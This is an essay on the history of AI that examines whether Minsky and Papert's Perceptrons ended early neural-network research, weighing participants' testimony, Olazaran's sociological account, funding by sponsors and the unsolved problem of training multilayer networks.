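Minsky's statements of 1981 and 1989 do not fit together well. In 1989 he cited SRI as a group that had given up perceptrons by the mid-1960s, hired one of his students and become a great center of symbolic AI. *Perceptrons*, published in 1969, cannot have stopped SRI's project. Other people might have kept publishing papers after the large projects ended, and the book could have stopped them. But Minsky was careless with numbers on this subject. His 1989 figure of "maybe thousands of projects" in the early 1960s is as hard to reconcile with the book as his earlier count of papers.

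Papert gave the most thoughtful of these accounts in the 1988 essay that Daily Papert reproduces. He admitted that there was "some hostility in the energy behind the research", and that he and Minsky had thought, as he still did, that practical projects were wasting money and effort on misleading uses of neural networks. But he said most of their motivation had been different. He contrasted early AI with the Wright brothers' first flight. A short flight is still a flight, but people call a little intelligence stupidity, so it is hard to judge whether a simple machine is a step forward. For example, an enthusiast could be impressed that the 1986 network learned exclusive-or (XOR) at all, while a skeptic could complain that it learned so slowly.

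Papert and Minsky had asked which tasks suit a given machine, instead of whether the machine was good. Papert said that more than half of the book consisted of findings favorable to perceptrons. He blamed its reception on AI's "universalism", a habit of looking for one mechanism behind all intelligence and judging every candidate as a whole. Readers in this culture took a precise account of what perceptrons could not do as proof that neural networks were universally bad. He acknowledged that he and Minsky had helped create this culture, and accused the new neural-network researchers of the same habit.

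The book's many positive theorems support Papert's defense. However, Minsky and Papert gave some encouragement to readers who extended its conclusions to all neural networks, by expressing a low opinion of multilayer networks in the book and in their 1971 report to sponsors. Papert's essay discusses how others used the theorems but does not address this opinion, which was the part of their case that later turned out to be wrong.

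Minsky conceded less as he got older. In his 2011 interview, he complained that neural-network researchers believed they had escaped the limits by training their machines "in a slightly different way". He said that because of this rumor, nobody had made further progress in understanding networks with many layers and no loops. His first complaint is half right, because backpropagation can learn parity but slows down steeply as inputs are added. Tesauro and Janssens had studied that slowdown in 1988, so he was wrong that nobody had made further progress.

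Widrow told Olazaran that when he first saw the book, he concluded that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron narrowly enough to prove that it couldn't do anything. He thought the mathematics was good but that his own networks were "so much more sophisticated". He was right that the theorems did not cover his networks, because each Adaline in a Madaline could examine the whole input, which the limits on order do not allow. But that sophistication had not helped his group train a second layer, so he had less reason to dismiss Minsky and Papert's opinion about multilayer learning.

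Stephen Grossberg wrote in 1989 that Minsky and Papert had drawn "sweeping conclusions about the entire field" from one line of research and had actively promoted those conclusions. He said he had seen their "intellectual indifference and political hostility" to his own discoveries while he was a professor at MIT. He is a valuable witness because he was there and stayed in the field. But in the passage Olazaran quotes, he mentions no grant, post or publication that he lost.

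### How criticism could have discouraged research

Conference debates are the best-documented way the controversy might have led researchers to abandon neural networks. Several people remembered the debates, and Rosenblatt discussed the controversy in his preface. But no researcher in Olazaran's interviews says that a debate made him stop. Nilsson, Rosen and Widrow all talked about the lack of progress in their own laboratories.

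Minsky and Papert both said they had worried about money going to perceptrons, so they had a motive to influence sponsors. Marshall Yovits of the ONR recalled that people at MIT disparaged both Rosenblatt and the ONR's support for him, and considered the ONR "not sufficiently scientific". This criticism reached Yovits but did not persuade him, and he was still defending Rosenblatt thirty years later. It is more likely to have had an effect at ARPA, where Rosen encountered a dislike of perceptrons.

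In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the most important early collection of AI papers. They explained that symbolic programs had made tangible progress towards intelligent machines, while progress with neural networks was "barely discernible". They accepted two papers on pattern recognition, but ten years later, according to the sociologist James Fleck, the organizers of the main AI conference decided not to take any on that subject. These exclusions are documented, and the first came six years before *Perceptrons*. There is no comparable evidence about refereeing, since none of the participants produced a referee's report that cited Minsky and Papert.

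The book's effect on students is the hardest to assess. Minsky said in 1981 that it left them nothing to do, but a student might also have avoided perceptrons because the laboratories with the best computers worked on something else. A count of doctoral theses by subject and year would be better evidence than anyone's memory. People trained in symbolic AI could also change a group's direction. At SRI, after Raphael arrived from MIT, Nilsson found that learning LISP "started to be more interesting than neural networks".

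### Olazaran's explanation

Olazaran starts from what the sociologist Harry Collins called interpretative flexibility, the idea that scientists can always, in principle, interpret a result in more than one way, for example by questioning the instruments or disputing what the result is relevant to. To explain how they eventually stop arguing in practice, Olazaran follows the sociologist Bruno Latour. One side gathers so many allies, including colleagues, sponsors, machines and earlier publications, that it becomes too hard for its opponents to keep disagreeing. On this view, scientists decide which side is technically superior by settling the dispute, so a historian cannot use technical superiority to explain why one side won.

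His account of the perceptron dispute runs as follows:

1. The theorems on parity and connectedness had at least two readings. Minsky and Papert saw serious failures, and Block saw limits that people share.
2. On multilayer networks, Minsky and Papert had an unfavorable guess and Block had a favorable one. Neither had a proof.
3. Minsky and Papert could point to short computer programs that solved the problems perceptrons could not. Symbolic AI also had ARPA's money and the best access to computers.
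4. Widrow and the SRI group had left the field by 1969, and Rosenblatt could not find enough support for an effective reply.
5. The unfavorable reading prevailed and spread to neural networks as a whole. Later researchers built on it and forgot that there had been a choice.

Collins compared accepted knowledge to a ship in a bottle. Once the glue has dried, it is hard to believe that the ship was ever a bundle of sticks. Olazaran also compares the perceptron dispute to one that Collins studied, over the physicist Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. One critic set out to "kill" Weber's findings and behaved as though publishing contrary measurements would not be enough. The comparison is helpful but imperfect. Physicists could dispute whether a detector worked, whereas people in the perceptron dispute disagreed about what Minsky and Papert's main proofs were relevant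 to, and nobody seems to have found a mistake in the proofs themselves.

In a 1996 article in *Social Studies of Science*, Olazaran argued that the official interpretation, that researchers had to abandon neural networks, arose from the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. Researchers in the area itself had continued to see several possible interpretations. An essay in Triple Ampersand takes up this distinction between an "official-history mode" and a "research-area mode" of describing a controversy. But the essay also repeats a piece of official history when it describes the AI winter as fifteen years without AI research, since symbolic AI was growing for much of that time.

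The revival is good evidence for part of this explanation. Minsky and Papert left their theorems unchanged in the 1988 edition, but by then researchers had largely stopped reading them as a verdict on neural networks in general, so something other than the proofs must have changed their view.

### The unsolved training problem

Olazaran concludes that the step from Minsky and Papert's arguments to the rejection of neural networks was neither "logical" nor "natural". He is right if he means that the theorems did not imply that neural networks should be rejected. Nobody had proved that hidden units could not learn, and they can.

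But researchers rarely need a proof that a method is impossible before they give up on it. By 1965 Widrow's group and SRI had both spent years looking for a general way to train a second layer. Rosen called the problem "most critical" and said that everybody was aware of it. Widrow told Olazaran that this work was frustrating while his work on antennas was successful, and implied that he chose antennas for that reason. He had a good reason to leave regardless of what ARPA preferred or Minsky said.

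Olazaran documents the problem thoroughly and calls it a "reverse salient", a term that the historian Thomas Hughes took from military history for a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind. He suggests that Minsky and Papert helped to "construct" it by singling it out in their book. This gives them too much credit, because Hawkins and Rosenblatt had both described the problem in print years earlier. The network builders were failing at a task they had set themselves, not one that symbolic AI had imposed on them.

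A strong reply in Olazaran's defense is that symbolic AI also had a central unsolved problem, the combinatorial explosion, and its researchers carried on anyway, with large grants and many students. How long people persist with a hard problem therefore depends partly on their resources. Paul Werbos's experience also supports Olazaran. He had a method for training hidden units in the 1970s but, if he remembered accurately, could interest hardly anyone in it. Settled opinion may well have delayed the solution, even if it did not create the problem.

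Olazaran's rule that technical superiority is always the outcome of a dispute raises a further difficulty, because it means that no evidence about how well the methods worked could ever count as a cause. The rule is a decision about how to write history, and the interviews cannot confirm it. The 1980s would be a good test of it. Olazaran describes how Rumelhart's group gained allies by linking neural networks with parallel computers, the research of the 1970s and the difficulties of symbolic AI. But the group also had a working method for training hidden units, which Widrow, Rosen and Rosenblatt had lacked, and an explanation that leaves this out would miss the clearest difference between the two periods.

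### Sponsors, standards and Bottou's question

Jon Guice's 1998 account gives ARPA the central role. This fits the growth of symbolic AI at a few well-funded universities and Rosen's long effort to win money for a robot. It explains the earlier departures less well, because ARPA was not the main sponsor of any of the three large neural-network projects. Dobson and Mosteirin argue more broadly that the Defense Department's Cold War priorities shaped early machine learning more than any other force. Those priorities help explain why anyone paid for a perceptron in 1958, but not, by themselves, why symbolic AI pulled ahead, since the same department paid for both.

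Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, discuss how one type of model replaces another, using deep learning as their example. Suppose method A works better with little data and method B with a lot. Which does better in a comparison depends on how much data the test provides. If many researchers adopt B, they collect more data and build hardware to suit it, and then test new methods under those conditions. B's success therefore helps set the standard for judging its rivals. Dotan and Milli add that such standards have social consequences. For instance, tests that reward huge amounts of computation favor organizations that can afford it.

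The introduction to *Computers and Thought* fits their argument well, although they do not apply it to the 1960s. Feigenbaum and Feldman judged research by its progress towards intelligent performance, and thought this difficult enough without "starting from scratch". By that standard, a program given expert knowledge would usually beat a machine that had to learn everything. If the editors had judged machines by how much they learned for themselves, Rosenblatt's perceptron would have looked better than most of the programs in the book. The argument works less well for the training problem, because a reliable way to train hidden units would have counted as progress by Rosenblatt's standard and probably by Minsky's too.

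Bottou first read *Perceptrons* in the late 1980s as the book that had supposedly killed perceptron research. In a note on his foreword to the 2017 reissue, he writes that he made progress only when he realized that whether it had done so "is the wrong question". He now prefers to ask what Minsky and Papert understood that other researchers had missed. This is probably the more useful question for someone building learning machines today, and the later experiments on parity and connectedness help to answer it. But the historical question remains. Minsky and Papert could have understood something important about computation and still have discouraged work that would have succeeded. They could also have been wrong about multilayer networks without changing anyone's career.
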